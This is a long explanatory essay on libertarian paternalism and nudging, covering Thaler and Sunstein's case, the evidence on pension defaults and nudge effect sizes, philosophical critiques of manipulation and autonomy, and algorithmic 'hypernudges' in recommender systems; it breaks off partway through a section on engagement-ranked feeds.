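# Libertarian paternalism and nudging by AI systems

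## What is libertarian paternalism, and how much do nudges do?

Libertarian paternalism is the view that institutions may steer people towards choices that make them better off, as long as people remain free to choose otherwise. It is paternalistic because institutions try to influence people's choices for their own good, and libertarian because they leave every option open. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein named the view and gave its main defence in two articles in 2003, then popularised it in their 2008 book *Nudge*.

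Choice architecture is the way options are arranged and presented, including their order, their wording and the default, which is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. To opt out is to choose something other than the default. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein (2008) call anyone who arranges the options a choice architect, including doctors who describe treatments, designers of ballot papers and parents who talk through schools with a child. They define a nudge as any feature of choice architecture that predictably changes behaviour "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives". It must also be easy and cheap to avoid. For example, putting fruit at eye level is a nudge, but banning junk food is not, because a ban forbids an option.

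### The argument of 2003

Thaler and Sunstein (2003) wrote *Libertarian Paternalism* for economists, many of whom, they said, considered "paternalistic" a derogatory word. They argued that this distaste rests on a testable and false assumption, that people nearly always choose in their own best interest. Their best evidence came from an earlier study by Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi. Employees brought in their retirement account statements, and the researchers showed them the range of retirement incomes to expect from three portfolios, labeled only A, B and C. One was the employee's own, and the others matched the average and the median choices of colleagues. Only 20% preferred their own portfolio to the median one. This is some evidence against the assumption because the employees judged the portfolios themselves. Thaler and Sunstein also cited the 61% of Americans who were overweight or obese.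 This supports their claim less well because it doesn't measure how many of those people would, on reflection, give up the food for better health.

In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein expect people to choose well when they have experience, good information and quick feedback, as with ice cream flavours, and less well when choosing among medical treatments or investments.

Thaler and Sunstein then consider the director of a company cafeteria, who discovers that the order of the dishes influences what customers take. She could pick the order that she thinks will leave customers best off, pick one at random, or pick the one that will make them as obese as possible. Thaler and Sunstein concede that the first option is paternalistic, but ask who would recommend either of the others. *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (Sunstein and Thaler, 2003), a longer companion article for lawyers, adds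 an option that an opponent of paternalism would prefer, which is to give customers what they would choose on their own. Sunstein and Thaler answer that this is much harder than it sounds, because if customers take more of whatever comes first, there may be no choice "on their own" for the director to copy.

*Nudge* opens with a thought experiment in which a cafeteria director raises or lowers the consumption of many foods by as much as 25% just by rearranging them. That figure is hypothetical, so it is not evidence. Sunstein and Thaler describe better evidence from a natural experiment in car insurance. New Jersey drivers got a cheaper policy with no right to sue by default, and about 20% paid to add the right. Pennsylvania drivers got a more expensive policy with a full right to sue by default, and 75% kept that right when they could have sold it back. Drivers in neighbouring states are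 unlikely to differ that much in how they feel about lawsuits.

On this account, the point about dishes and insurance policies applies to any form that someone might leave blank. An employer who sets up a pension plan must decide what happens to staff who never return the paperwork, and the default contribution does not have to be zero. Requiring everyone to tick a box does not avoid the problem either, because many people would rather not choose, and the employer would be overriding that wish. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that the anti-paternalist position is, in an important respect, incoherent, though critics reply that deliberate steering is different from unavoidable influence.

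The last step in the argument is that this steering coerces nobody, so even an ardent libertarian should accept it. The cafeteria director who puts fruit before dessert has not removed any options. Sunstein and Thaler admit that the boundary is one of degree and depends on how burdensome it is to refuse. A seat-belt law with a large fine is not libertarian, but it comes closer to being so as the expected fine falls towards zero. They accept some burden themselves, as in their example of an employer who requires a waiting period, and perhaps a talk with an adviser, before anyone may leave a pension plan. Such a requirement is not obviously "easy and cheap to avoid", the condition they set for a nudge five years later.

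The standard for "better off" also changed between the article and the book. In 2003 Thaler and Sunstein wanted it "measured as objectively as possible" and declined to equate people's welfare with what they actually choose. In *Nudge* the goal is to make choosers better off "as judged by themselves". The two standards are closer than their wording suggests, because both texts appeal to the decisions people would make with complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and full self-control. Still, a planner who follows the earlier wording can cite body weight or a pension balance as evidence that people are better off, while one who follows the later wording has to know what each person would think about eating dessert after reflection, and their judgments will differ.

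### How a planner should choose a default

Thaler and Sunstein prefer to compare the possible arrangements by cost-benefit analysis. Their main example is automatic enrolment, in which an employer puts new staff into a pension plan unless they opt out. Some employees gain, particularly if the employer also contributes, and some lose, such as those who need every dollar now. Thaler and Sunstein guessed that the gains exceed the losses, partly because saving too little for retirement usually harms a person more than saving too much.

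The analyst cannot value these effects by the usual method of asking people what they would pay, because their answers depend on the default. Sunstein and Thaler cite a study of American law students who would give up a median of $6,000 in salary for two extra weeks of holiday. When the law instead gave them those weeks as a right they could waive, they wanted $13,000 to give them up.

Planners often lack the information or money for a full analysis, so Thaler and Sunstein offer three proxies. The first is to adopt whatever the majority would choose if asked outright. This fails when the majority's answer depends on the default, which they call the problem of circularity. The second is to make everyone choose explicitly, though some of those choices may be ill-informed. The third is to adopt the default that the fewest people opt out of.

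The standard example comes from a large American health care and insurance company. Until April 1998, its staff had to sign up for its 401(k) plan, a tax-favoured retirement account into which employees pay a share of their salary. From then on, the company enrolled new staff automatically, at 3% of pay in a money market fund, unless they declined. Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, found that 49% of employees who had to opt in took part, compared with 86% of those enrolled automatically.

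Because 49% of employees left the first default and 14% left the second, automatic enrolment wins by a wide margin under the fewest-opt-outs rule. Yet if employees had held settled views about saving and acted on them, participation would have been the same under both systems. The 37-point gap in participation represents people who end up wherever the default puts them, so the rule is wrong to count their staying put as a preference when the default produced it.

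Those two figures also compare employees with different tenures, and participation rises with tenure. The opt-in employees had been with the company for 15 to 27 months and the automatically enrolled ones for 3 to 15. When the opt-in group had been there for 3 to 15 months, 37% had joined, although they had been eligible for only three months by then. With that figure, the gap is 49 points, which would mean that about half the workforce followed whichever default applied.

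The circularity is even clearer in how much people saved. Of all the staff hired under automatic enrolment, 61% had exactly the default combination of 3% of pay in the money market fund, compared with only 1% of earlier hires. The default was successful if judged by how many people stayed with it, but strange given what people chose when they filled in the form themselves. Because some employees would have chosen a higher rate if left alone, Sunstein and Thaler were less confident that a complete analysis would favour that version of the scheme.

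Madrian and Shea attributed employees' tendency to stay with the default both to procrastination and to employees taking the default as advice from the company. In 2003 Thaler and Sunstein thought the choice among such explanations did not much matter, since defaults influence people either way. But it does matter for the fewest-opt-outs rule, because an employee who followed what looked like sound advice may be content with the result, whereas one who never looked at the paperwork has expressed no view.

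Thaler and Benartzi designed Save More Tomorrow to address the problem of low default contribution rates. Employees agree in advance to increase their contributions whenever they get a pay rise, and they stay in the scheme until they opt out or reach the plan's maximum. At the first company to use it, those who joined went from saving 3.5% of pay to 11.6% in a little over two years and three pay rises, and very few dropped out. They were volunteers and presumably among the keener savers, so these figures are a poor guide to the scheme's effect on a whole workforce.

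### How large the average nudge is

Pension defaults are the field's best-known success. For nudges in general, the usual starting point is a 2022 meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues, which pooled 447 effects from behavioural experiments and found an average Cohen's d of about 0.43. Cohen's d is the difference between the average outcomes of the nudged and comparison groups, divided by the standard deviation. An effect of 0.43 would move the average person to roughly the 67th percentile of the comparison group, which is a lot for an intervention as slight as a reworded letter.

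Journals prefer statistically significant results, so failed nudges tend to go unpublished, and luck inflates the published estimates. Later in 2022, Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data with a correction for this bias. The average effect fell to 0.04, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.14, and they concluded that no evidence for an overall effect remained. The interventions varied widely and some may still work, but this result leaves no reason to expect a sizeable effect from an intervention just because it is a nudge.

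*A frequentist local false discovery rate* (2025) reanalyzes this dataset. It sets aside the question of missing studies by keeping only the 261 results significant at the 5% level. It estimates that around 32% of the weakest results that still counted as discoveries are false alarms. If that is right, most of the stronger findings reflect some real effect, though it may be small.

P-hacking is the practice of adjusting an analysis until the result becomes significant. Cai, Pernoud and Xu (2026), in *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?*, estimate that in the nudge data it may have offset as much as 54% of the bias from selective publication. When journals publish little except significant results and nobody p-hacks, the published estimates tend to be those that chance has made large. A researcher who p-hacks a modest estimate just over the significance threshold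 adds a smaller number to the published record, which pulls the average down towards the truth. Cai and colleagues call the evidence suggestive, and it depends on assumptions about how true effects are distributed. By their account, the published average is still too high.

DellaVigna and Linos (2022) avoided publication bias by obtaining the full records, failures included, of two American "nudge units", teams that run trials for government agencies. Across 126 randomised trials covering some 23 million people, the average nudge raised take-up of the desired behaviour by 1.4 percentage points. In trials published in academic journals, the average was 8.7 points. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, note that publication bias accounts for 60 to 70% of the difference, and that the comparison excludes nudges that change a default.

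The government figure is probably the better guide to what an agency can expect from a new letter or a redesigned form. The effect is small, but these changes cost little. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) cites research by Allcott which found that letters comparing a household's electricity use with its neighbours' cut consumption by about 2% on average, and a utility can send such letters to many households.

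### Why a large effect on enrolment can be a small effect on wealth

Defaults affect the immediate outcome more than other nudges do. A 2019 meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues found a large average effect, and few people dispute that automatic enrolment gets more people into pension plans. It is less certain that it increases how much they save, and the original company's data already gave reason to doubt it.

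Among employees with 3 to 15 months' service, automatic enrolment more than doubled participation but raised average saving by about one percentage point of pay. Under the opt-in system, 37% took part and paid in an average of 7.4% of salary. Under automatic enrolment, 86% took part and paid in an average of 4.4%. Averaged over everyone, including those who saved nothing, contributions rose from about 2.7% of pay to 3.8%. Part of the reason saving rose so little is that the low default drew in people who would have joined anyway at another rate; Madrian and Shea put this group at about 12% of the new staff. In the published version of their paper, quoted in Econlib's *Nudge and Stuck* (2011), they warned that such behaviour might leave total 401(k) savings lower after only a few years than under a plan that requires an active decision.

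Choi and colleagues studied the longer-run effects at nine firms that, between 2005 and 2011, introduced automatic enrolment, automatic escalation (a default under which contributions rise every year unless the employee opts out) or both. Each policy applied only to new staff, so the researchers could compare 62,430 people who joined in the year after the change with 55,937 who joined in the year before. They converted each person's contributions, forfeited employer money and withdrawals into a constant saving rate.

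Automatic enrolment and escalation appeared to raise saving by 2.6% of income when measured with the methods of the early studies. The average increase was 0.6% when everything was counted. For someone earning $50,000, that is $300 a year instead of $1,300. Automatic enrolment alone added 0.6%, escalation on top of existing automatic enrolment added 0.2%, and the two together added 0.8%.

Much of the shrinkage occurs because workers who aren't automatically enrolled eventually sign up themselves. A chart in NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* shows that participation among workers hired before automatic enrolment rose from about 25% in the first month to 80% by the twentieth. A default that brings enrolment forward by a year or so therefore has a large effect on enrolment statistics but little effect on how much people save over their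 working lives.

Fewer employees also stayed with escalation than its designers had hoped. In a wider sample of 21 firms, 43% of employees accepted the first scheduled increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. Earlier research had put acceptance at about 85%, mostly by counting people who had not opted out before the first increase was due. Records from Vanguard, a large plan administrator, show a rate of around 60%. When Choi and colleagues assumed that rate, the estimated effect of adding escalation rose to 0.9% of income, still well below early expectations.

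Job changes account for the rest of the lost savings. Many employees leave before they are entitled to keep their employer's contributions, and they cash out 42% of their balances when they go. Small accounts are especially likely to be cashed out, and automatic enrolment creates many of them.

Nine firms are a small sample, and the calculation assumes that people who leave go to an employer with an identical plan and behave there as before. But newer work with more data supports the same conclusion. In *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, Choukhmane (2025) used more than 100 American plans and a representative British panel. He reproduced the familiar gains at 12 months but found them much weaker at 36 months, when the average increase in saving was modest, although savings had become more equal. His model fits this pattern if people act as though leaving a default costs them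 about $250, which is less than previous estimates and enough to delay many people but not to stop them permanently.

Some of the extra pension money is also, in effect, borrowed. In Britain, increased unsecured debt offset about 20% of the gain from automatic enrolment, according to *How Much Does 401(k) Auto-Enrollment Help Workers Save for Retirement?* from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College. Choi and colleagues add that the people enrolled became more likely to hold a mortgage and less likely to fall into financial distress, so the debt is not clearly a sign of harm.

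Choi and colleagues see job changes as the weak point in American pensions. They suggest carrying a worker's contribution rate over to the next employer, which is an ordinary default. They also suggest making savings from earlier jobs harder to withdraw, which starts to go beyond a nudge because it restricts what people may do with their money.

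## Do nudges respect the people they steer?

Most critics of nudging accept that a nudge leaves people's options open, but argue that an institution can still fail to respect people, for instance by relying on them not to notice what it is doing. A smaller group argues that nudges are too weak for the problems that justify them.

### Does it matter that someone meant to influence the choice?

Thaler and Sunstein first defend nudging by pointing out that the dishes in a cafeteria have to be in some order. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch responded in a 2010 article that Collins (2018) quotes at length in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* They agree that some influence is unavoidable, but argue that nobody has to arrange the options to influence people. They define autonomy as the control people have over their own evaluations and deliberation. An employer who offers a pension plan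 for the first time gives her staff a new option. But if she enrols them because she expects them never to get round to leaving, she substitutes her judgement for theirs. Hausman and Welch write that "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another", even where chance would have distorted the choice just as much.

Sunstein (2015), in *Nudging and Choice Architecture*, replies that it is pointless to object to nudging in general, because the weather, customs and markets steer people too. He thinks reasonable objections concern particular nudges. Sunstein (2016), in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, adds in reply to critics that people keep their agency as long as they can choose otherwise, and that they already live among defaults. Much of contract law, for example, consists of terms that apply unless the parties agree on something else. This is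 a good answer to anyone who wants the state to stop influencing people altogether, but a weaker one to Hausman and Welch, because the weather, unlike someone who designs a nudge, does not influence people on purpose.

Still, Hausman and Welch concede that shaping choices must be permissible where it is unavoidable. They also see no threat in a cooling-off period or a requirement to choose, since neither pushes people towards a particular option. Once an employer knows what each default does, keeping the default contribution at zero is also a decision about how much her staff will save, so her intention alone can't condemn a pension default. The objection is stronger where the planner could easily have left people alone.

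### When is a nudge manipulative?

The philosopher Luc Bovens is more concerned with how nudges work. In *The Ethics of Nudge* (2008), he argues that the psychological mechanisms behind them "typically work better in the dark". For example, people add an expensive radio to a new car, although they would never pay that much for the same radio a day later. When someone points this out, they try to correct themselves, which suggests that they were not acting on a principle they accept. Similarly, a customer who takes the fruit because it comes first has not acted on a reason she would endorse, even if, on reflection, she wants fruit. Bovens also worries that people who are used to nudges may take less responsibility for their own welfare, though he calls this an empirical question that is hard to test.

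The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who reviewed Sunstein's work in The New York Review of Books in 2014, finds something insulting about the whole approach. He objects that a good pension default takes advantage of his failure to think about retirement instead of teaching him to think about it. He thinks the approach resembles what Bernard Williams called "Government House utilitarianism", in which a colonial elite hands out simple rules to people it does not trust with the reasons. Individual nudges seem sensible to Waldron, but he is less sure about "nudge-world", where choice architects shape almost every decision, and he would rather become a better chooser.

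Sunstein replies by asking what could be demeaning about automatic enrolment when anyone may opt out. According to Waldron, Sunstein also suggests that people who talk about autonomy are often making a quick judgement about welfare. That is too dismissive, since a person can think that a decision was good for her and still resent how someone got her to make it. An essay on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, objects that Sunstein fails to distinguish three ideas of dignity: furthering people's autonomous decisions, not humiliating them, and treating them as ends. A right to opt out protects autonomous decisions, but people may still find the arrangement humiliating.

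Whether any of this is manipulation depends on the definition. Sunstein has defined an influence as manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. The philosopher Robert Noggle holds instead that manipulators try to get others to make a mistake, by instilling beliefs, desires or emotions that the manipulators themselves consider faulty. A con artist does this when he wins trust he knows he doesn't deserve.

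Neither definition counts an ordinary GPS as manipulative. The driver enters a destination, and the device recommends a route she can check against a map. It would be different if the manufacturer secretly sent drivers past a sponsor's restaurants, because they would wrongly believe they were on the best route.

Warning labels are usually acceptable too, since a sentence about the risks of smoking gives the smoker something to think about. It is less clear whether a photograph of a diseased lung is acceptable. On Sunstein's definition, that depends on whether the picture prompts reflection or only disgust. On Noggle's, it depends on whether the designers want smokers to be more afraid than the danger warrants, which is unlikely given how dangerous smoking is.

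The two definitions differ most over defaults. Automatic enrolment that works because employees never look at the form does not engage their deliberation at all, so it looks manipulative by Sunstein's definition unless "sufficiently" sets a very low bar. It looks less manipulative by Noggle's definition, because the employer is only trying to make existing inattention less harmful, not to give anyone a false belief or a foolish desire. That defence does not apply to a company that makes an expensive option the default in the hope that customers will overlook it.

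Sunstein separates educative nudges, such as labels, warnings and reminders, from architectural nudges, such as automatic enrolment in free school lunches. The distinction, which he repeated in *Nudging and Its Discontents* (November 2026), supports his view that an objection to defaults may not apply to warnings. He is broadly right, but a nudge that conveys information may still mislead. Waldron gives the example of drunk driving. American officials tell the public that alcohol is responsible for 31% of traffic deaths. They do not say that adults report about 112 million drunk drives a year, while crashes involving alcohol killed 10,228 people in 2010, or about one death for every 11,000 drunk drives. Both statements are accurate, but on Noggle's account, publicising the 31% would be manipulative if officials chose it to make people overestimate the danger of a single trip.

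### How much openness is enough?

Sunstein's main safeguard against manipulation is transparency, meaning that governments should be open about their nudges and defend them in public. Bovens tests this with the example of a government that inserts subliminal pictures of happy people eating carrots into a television programme. Thaler and Sunstein reject such messages even if the government announces the policy, because viewers cannot detect them. But a government can announce either policy, so an announcement cannot explain why the placement of fruit in a cafeteria is acceptable when subliminal messages are not. Bovens proposes that a watchful person must be able, in principle, to recognise each instance of the influence, which is possible when customers can see where the fruit is but not when the image is subliminal.

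This standard is less demanding than requiring a sign beside the fruit to explain why it comes first, which Bovens expects would weaken the effect. It also leaves a gap, because a customer may see that the fruit comes first without knowing that the order affects what she takes. The case for the sign is stronger if it barely weakens the effect. Loewenstein and colleagues found in 2015 that alerting people to a default did not change their behaviour, although later experiments by the economists Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein suggest that it sometimes does.

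*Power to Nudge* considers the objection that a government allowed to nudge widely gains unchecked power over citizens if neither individuals nor voters can easily control the nudges. Transparency helps only if citizens can act on what they learn.

### How people judge nudges

In surveys, people usually approve of nudges. Sunstein cites a study in which Hagman and colleagues asked 952 people in Sweden and the United States about eight nudges. Majorities in both countries supported six of them. Most of the Americans did not accept the other two, which would have made people organ donors and added a carbon charge to their air fares unless they opted out. Sunstein infers that people object when a planner uses their inertia to lead them into something expensive or morally troubling.

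Approval of this kind may only show that people like the goal. In *The People's Perspective on Libertarian-Paternalistic Policies*, Arad and Rubinstein (2018) tried to separate people's views of the goal from their views of the method, using online experiments with undergraduates at universities in Germany, Israel and the United States.

In one experiment, 1,117 Israeli, American and German students imagined that their employer offered a savings account with an attractive interest rate, which locked the money away for ten years. Some could choose to join an arrangement that would pay in 8% of their salary until they cancelled it. Between 74% and 79% in each country said they would join. Others learned that the government had required employers to make this arrangement the default. Of these, 68 to 70% of the Israelis said they would stay in it, as did 60 to 65% of the Americans and 42 to 55%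 of the Germans. The government's involvement seems to have led some students to turn down an arrangement they would otherwise have chosen. A real default would probably keep more people enrolled, because people can forget about it, whereas the students had to answer the question.

Another experiment compared two government policies for improving diets, a phone app with nutritional information about restaurant dishes and a rule that menus must list the healthiest dishes first. Arad and Rubinstein varied how well the menu rule worked and asked the students each time which policy they preferred. Between 21% and 37%, depending on the country, preferred the app even when it was less effective. Nearly half of this group would have given up at least 12% in effectiveness to get it. These figures exclude the 14% to 25% of students who wanted no government action on diet.

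In the last experiment, the government required workplace cafeterias to play background music that unconsciously influenced people to eat less unhealthy food. Between 55% and 67% of students preferred green labels on healthy dishes, even if the labels worked less well. Hardly anyone disagreed with the goal. Concern about manipulation best predicted opposition in Germany and Israel, while Americans who objected worried more about personal responsibility and where such policies might lead. Fewer students objected when an employer chose the music, although the difference was small in Germany.

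The comparisons show that many people care about the method and would give up something for a more open one. A cost-benefit analysis that counts only pension balances or calories omits this preference. However, students' answers to hypothetical questions are a poor guide to exact levels of public support, and mood-altering music is an unusually covert nudge.

### Do planners know what people want?

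A planner who wants to make people better off "as judged by themselves" has to find out how they judge. Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, recounts that John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek both doubted that outsiders could know enough. Mill thought ordinary people have far better means of knowing what is good for them than anyone else has. Sunstein answers that people can know how they feel now without knowing how they will feel later, and that outsiders may predict those later feelings better when the subject is technical.

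The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman object that behavioural research often shows that people choose inconsistently, but not which choice is the mistake. Someone may be patient in January and impatient in June, or choose one meal when hungry and another when full. If a planner decides that the patient or well-fed choice reflects what the person really wants, she is adding her own judgement.

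Sunstein replies with seven short stories about a man named Jones. In one, Jones pays extra for a radio identical to a cheaper one. In another, he picks a health insurance plan that is worse than the alternative in some ways and better in none. In a third, he thinks joining his employer's pension plan is an excellent idea but puts it off for five years. Sunstein says we don't need a theory of rationality to see that Jones has gone wrong.

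The stories show that people make mistakes, but these cases are easy to judge partly because Sunstein tells the reader what Jones thinks. An employer sees only an empty form, which looks the same whether the employee is procrastinating or needs the money now. The insurance case is better evidence, because a planner can see that one plan is worse without knowing anything about Jones. Reminders also require little knowledge, since people who don't want to act can ignore them, but setting a default savings rate requires much more.

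The economist Robert Sugden doubts that even Thaler and Sunstein's ideally informed and self-controlled chooser would always have a definite preference. A customer who takes cake when the cake comes first and fruit when the fruit does could know everything about calories and still have no settled view about how much pleasure to give up for her health. Hausman (2022) makes a related criticism in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, arguing that judging nudges by people's "purified" preferences is inconsistent with the finding of behavioural economics that people have no stable ranking of their options.

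Sunstein (2024) accepts that this raises hard questions, such as whether to count people's judgements from before or after the nudge, and what to do if the choice architecture creates the preference. He treats people's judgements as a good but imperfect test of their welfare. In the 2020 article he proposes that regulators should presume in favour of people's choices if those choices are informed and sufficiently free of bias. They could set the presumption aside if a choice would make someone's life go badly.

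One of Sunstein's examples is a car buyer who turns down a $75 safety package that includes a rear-view camera. If she underestimated the risk of an accident, a nudge towards the camera helps her get what she already wants, which he calls means paternalism. But she may have understood the risk and preferred to keep the money. Overruling her would then be ends paternalism, and it is hard to call her better off as judged by herself.

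Planners also have biases and interests of their own. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer accuses supporters of nudging of assuming that choice architects are benevolent. Sunstein rejects this, saying he prefers nudges to mandates largely because officials may be ignorant or self-interested, and people can refuse a bad nudge.

### How much is the right to opt out worth?

That defence depends on people refusing. Riccardo Rebonato, whose 2012 book *Taking Liberties* Sunstein still considers the best book of criticisms, argues that they often won't. He distinguishes a formal right to reverse a decision from a real ability to do so. A planner who chooses a default because inertia will keep people there cannot also rely on the opt-out as the main protection, because the same inertia stops people from using it.

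The pension evidence partly supports Rebonato. The right to opt out did not protect the employees who stayed at a 3% default when they would otherwise have saved more. But most employees did not accept scheduled contribution increases, so people do leave some defaults. The right to opt out is probably worth more when a cost appears on every payslip than it is for organ donation, where nothing prompts people to reconsider.

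Sunstein agrees with the philosopher Chris Mills that nudges threaten autonomy much less if opting out is easy and the planner is open about the nudge. He also accepts that asking people to choose is sometimes better than setting a default. Asking answers Rebonato's objection where it is practical, but it puts some burden on people who would rather not decide.

### Are nudges too weak?

If people's mistakes are as serious as behavioural economists say, it may seem odd to let people keep making them. The philosopher Sarah Conly defends bans and mandates for this reason in *Against Autonomy*. According to First Things' *Justifying Paternalism*, she thinks governments should weigh the costs and benefits of each intervention and should not rule out coercion even when people harm only themselves.

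One advantage of coercion over a hidden nudge is that everyone can see it. Hausman and Welch, who support seat-belt laws, point out that a driver who buckles up to avoid a fine has still decided to do so, unlike someone who brushes his teeth because of a subliminal message. But a mandate also binds people with good reasons to choose differently, even if the official who wrote it was wrong. Sunstein's disagreement with Conly is partly one of degree. He accepts that a ban on trans fats, for example, can count as means paternalism if it serves the ends consumers already have.

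The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein object on political grounds. They argue that studying individual behaviour has distracted researchers and governments from reforming the systems people live in, and that companies opposed to regulation have encouraged this. For instance, a campaign about personal carbon footprints may take attention away from a carbon tax.

In his November 2026 article, Sunstein answers such objections by saying that nobody thinks governments should only nudge. From 2009 to 2012 he ran the White House office that reviews regulations, and he says that the vast majority of the more than 2,000 regulations issued in that time did not involve nudging. One can support both graphic warnings on cigarettes and high cigarette taxes. He adds that there is "no reliable evidence" that nudges crowd out stronger measures, and that he has never seen it happen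 in North America or Europe.

His own record fairly answers the charge that supporters of nudging care only about nudging. It is weaker evidence about crowding out, which could happen without anyone intending it and would be hard for an official to notice, because there is no record of a tax that nobody proposed.

Experiments can test for the effect more directly. In *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019), Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein asked people whether they would introduce a carbon tax, and found less support when a green-energy default was also on offer. The effect disappeared when the researchers reduced the perceived cost of the tax and told people how little the default would achieve. But Sparkman, Attari and Weber found in 2021 that focusing people on their own sustainable behaviour rarely reduced their support for climate policy and sometimes increased it. Sunstein's claim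 is therefore too strong if it covers public opinion, although lower support in a survey does not mean that a law will fail. Governments that fear the effect can easily counter it by being honest about how little most nudges do.

### Which objections apply to every nudge?

Any nudge could cause crowding out, because a warning label can make the government appear to be acting just as a default can. The knowledge problem also applies to all nudges, but to very different degrees. A driver tells the GPS where she wants to go, whereas an employer who sets a default has to guess what the employees who never fill in the form want.

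The objections about manipulation and opting out depend much more on the kind of nudge. They are most serious for architectural nudges that work through inertia or inattention, and apply to educative nudges mainly when the message is misleading. Hausman and Welch's objection to deliberate steering covers any nudge that does more than give people reasons, so it applies to a frightening photograph and to a default, but not to a plain statement of the risks.

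## What changes when an algorithm arranges the options?

Employers and cafeteria directors usually arrange the options the same way for everybody and seldom revise the arrangement. A recommender system, which is software that selects and ranks items such as posts or products, gives each person a different arrangement and can change it after every click. These differences affect how easily people can avoid the influence, how well they can understand it and who is responsible for it.

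### The speed hump and Google Maps

In *‘Hypernudge’* (2016), the legal scholar Karen Yeung coined the term for a nudge that software personalises and continuously updates, using data about its target and about other people. She compares a speed hump with the navigation in Google Maps. Drivers are free to take the hump at full speed, if they accept the jolt, and to ignore the suggested route. But the hump slows an ambulance as much as a speeding car, whereas Google Maps adapts to each driver.

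In Yeung's account, data reshape the choice environment in three ways. A driver's own behaviour changes what she sees next, as when she misses a turning and her navigation software gives her a new route. Her data also go back to the choice architect, who can store them and reuse them for other purposes. Trends across the whole population change her options too, as when the software reroutes her around congestion.

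Yeung considers hypernudges "extremely powerful". A speed hump affects one or two vehicles at a time, while Facebook can influence millions of users at once and knows far more about them than they know about Facebook. These are good reasons to worry about one company's total influence, but they don't show that any single user is easy to influence. The published effects of ordinary nudges shrank under scrutiny, which is a reason to measure how much hypernudges affect individual users.

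Google Maps is also a fairly harmless example, because the driver chooses the destination. Yeung is more troubled by cases where the company chooses the goal, such as Facebook features that keep people logged in so that they see more advertising.

### Is a hypernudge a new kind of nudge?

In *Finding the 'nudge' in hypernudge*, the economist Stuart Mills (2022) defines hypernudges as "systems of nudges which change over time and in response to feedback". He thinks personalisation alone doesn't make a hypernudge, because a nudge can be personal without much technology. In one American programme, school districts texted students about their applications for university financial aid. A short script checked whether each student had started, half finished or completed the form, and adjusted the message. The texts went out at set intervals and responded only to the student's own progress, whereas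 Google Maps reacts immediately and draws on many other sources of data.

Mills thinks the more important difference is that a hypernudge continues after people ignore it. A speed hump has no further effect on a driver who has sped over it, but a driver who ignores Google Maps keeps getting new instructions until she complies or switches it off. Similarly, someone who skips a recommended video immediately gets a different one. Mills cites the philosopher Marjolein Lanzing, who argues that people can opt out of a hypernudge only by quitting the service. People lose little by quitting a map app, but quitting a social network can mean losing touch with friends.

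This may look like a quarrel about words, but it affects whether these systems meet Thaler and Sunstein's condition that a nudge must be easy and cheap to avoid. Each recommended video meets it, since skipping one takes a flick of the thumb. The whole feed may not. A platform that defends its feed by pointing out how easily users can skip a video has defended only one nudge in the system. (Mills doubts that even the speed hump qualifies, because ignoring it can damage the car.)

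People also struggle to understand what a hypernudge responds to. In 2013 the engineer in charge of Facebook's News Feed said its ranking used up to 100,000 variables. A rough magazine analysis a year later attributed 75% of the variation to just five. Some researchers propose letting users set the weights, for example 25% for how recent a post is and 50% for its likes. Mills replies that users still wouldn't know how the platform measures something like similarity to earlier posts, or why it lets them adjust five variables and not the others.

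### The choice architect as a selector

Mills and Sætra (2022) argue in *The autonomous choice architect* that software can arrange options because the task is basically selection. A choice architect has an objective and a set of known designs. She selects the option to promote and may also select a method, such as a default or a message about what other people do. Inventing new designs still takes human creativity, but a machine can pick among existing ones.

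Their account is verbal, but it translates easily into symbols. Let D be the set of available designs, x what the architect knows about the user, and V a number that measures the objective, such as 1 for a click and 0 for no click. The architect picks the design d in D with the highest value of

E[V | d, x],

which is the average V to expect when a user with characteristics x sees design d. An employer who designs one pension form has few designs and knows little about each employee. A recommender system has a great many designs and a detailed x, and it revises its estimates after every response.

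The formula does not require V to measure the user's welfare. Mills and Sætra generally call a design "effective" when many people choose what the architect wants, whether or not that choice is good for them.

An invented example shows how much depends on V. Lena opens a video app after work, and the app ranks three videos for her. The table gives the chance that she plays each video if it is ranked first, and the rating she would give it on reflection the next day. The last column multiplies the two, so a video she doesn't play counts as zero.

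| Video | Chance that she plays it | Rating on reflection (0–10) | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity feud | 30% | 1 | 0.3 |
| Football highlights | 20% | 3 | 0.6 |
| Spanish lesson | 10% | 9 | 0.9 |

If V is a click, the app puts the feud first, the football second and the lesson last. If V is Lena's considered rating, the order reverses, whether or not the app allows for the chance that she plays each video. The three videos are the same in both cases, and she can scroll past any of them just as easily. Her freedom to opt out therefore doesn't show whether the app is helping or exploiting her, and one has to know what it maximises to judge that.

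Her clicks won't settle the matter either, because a system that learns from clicks will record the feud as a success every evening she plays it. Pension defaults have the same circularity.

Yeung cites a 2015 description of Facebook's News Feed, as do Mills and Sætra, in which the average user had access to about 1,500 posts a day and looked at about 300. Facebook didn't block the rest, and a determined user could find them by visiting her friends' pages. But in practice, ranking a post low enough is close to removing it.

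### What people click and what they say they want

Most social media platforms rank posts largely by predicted engagement, meaning clicks, likes, replies and time spent. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, argue that manipulative and addictive design predictably follows from engagement-based business models. Whether engagement is a bad guide to what users want is a separate, empirical question.

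Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the algorithmic feed on Twitter, now X, with a chronological one in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they collected about ten tweets that the algorithm had ranked highest for each of 806 users, and about ten that a chronological feed would have shown that user at the same moment. The users then said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

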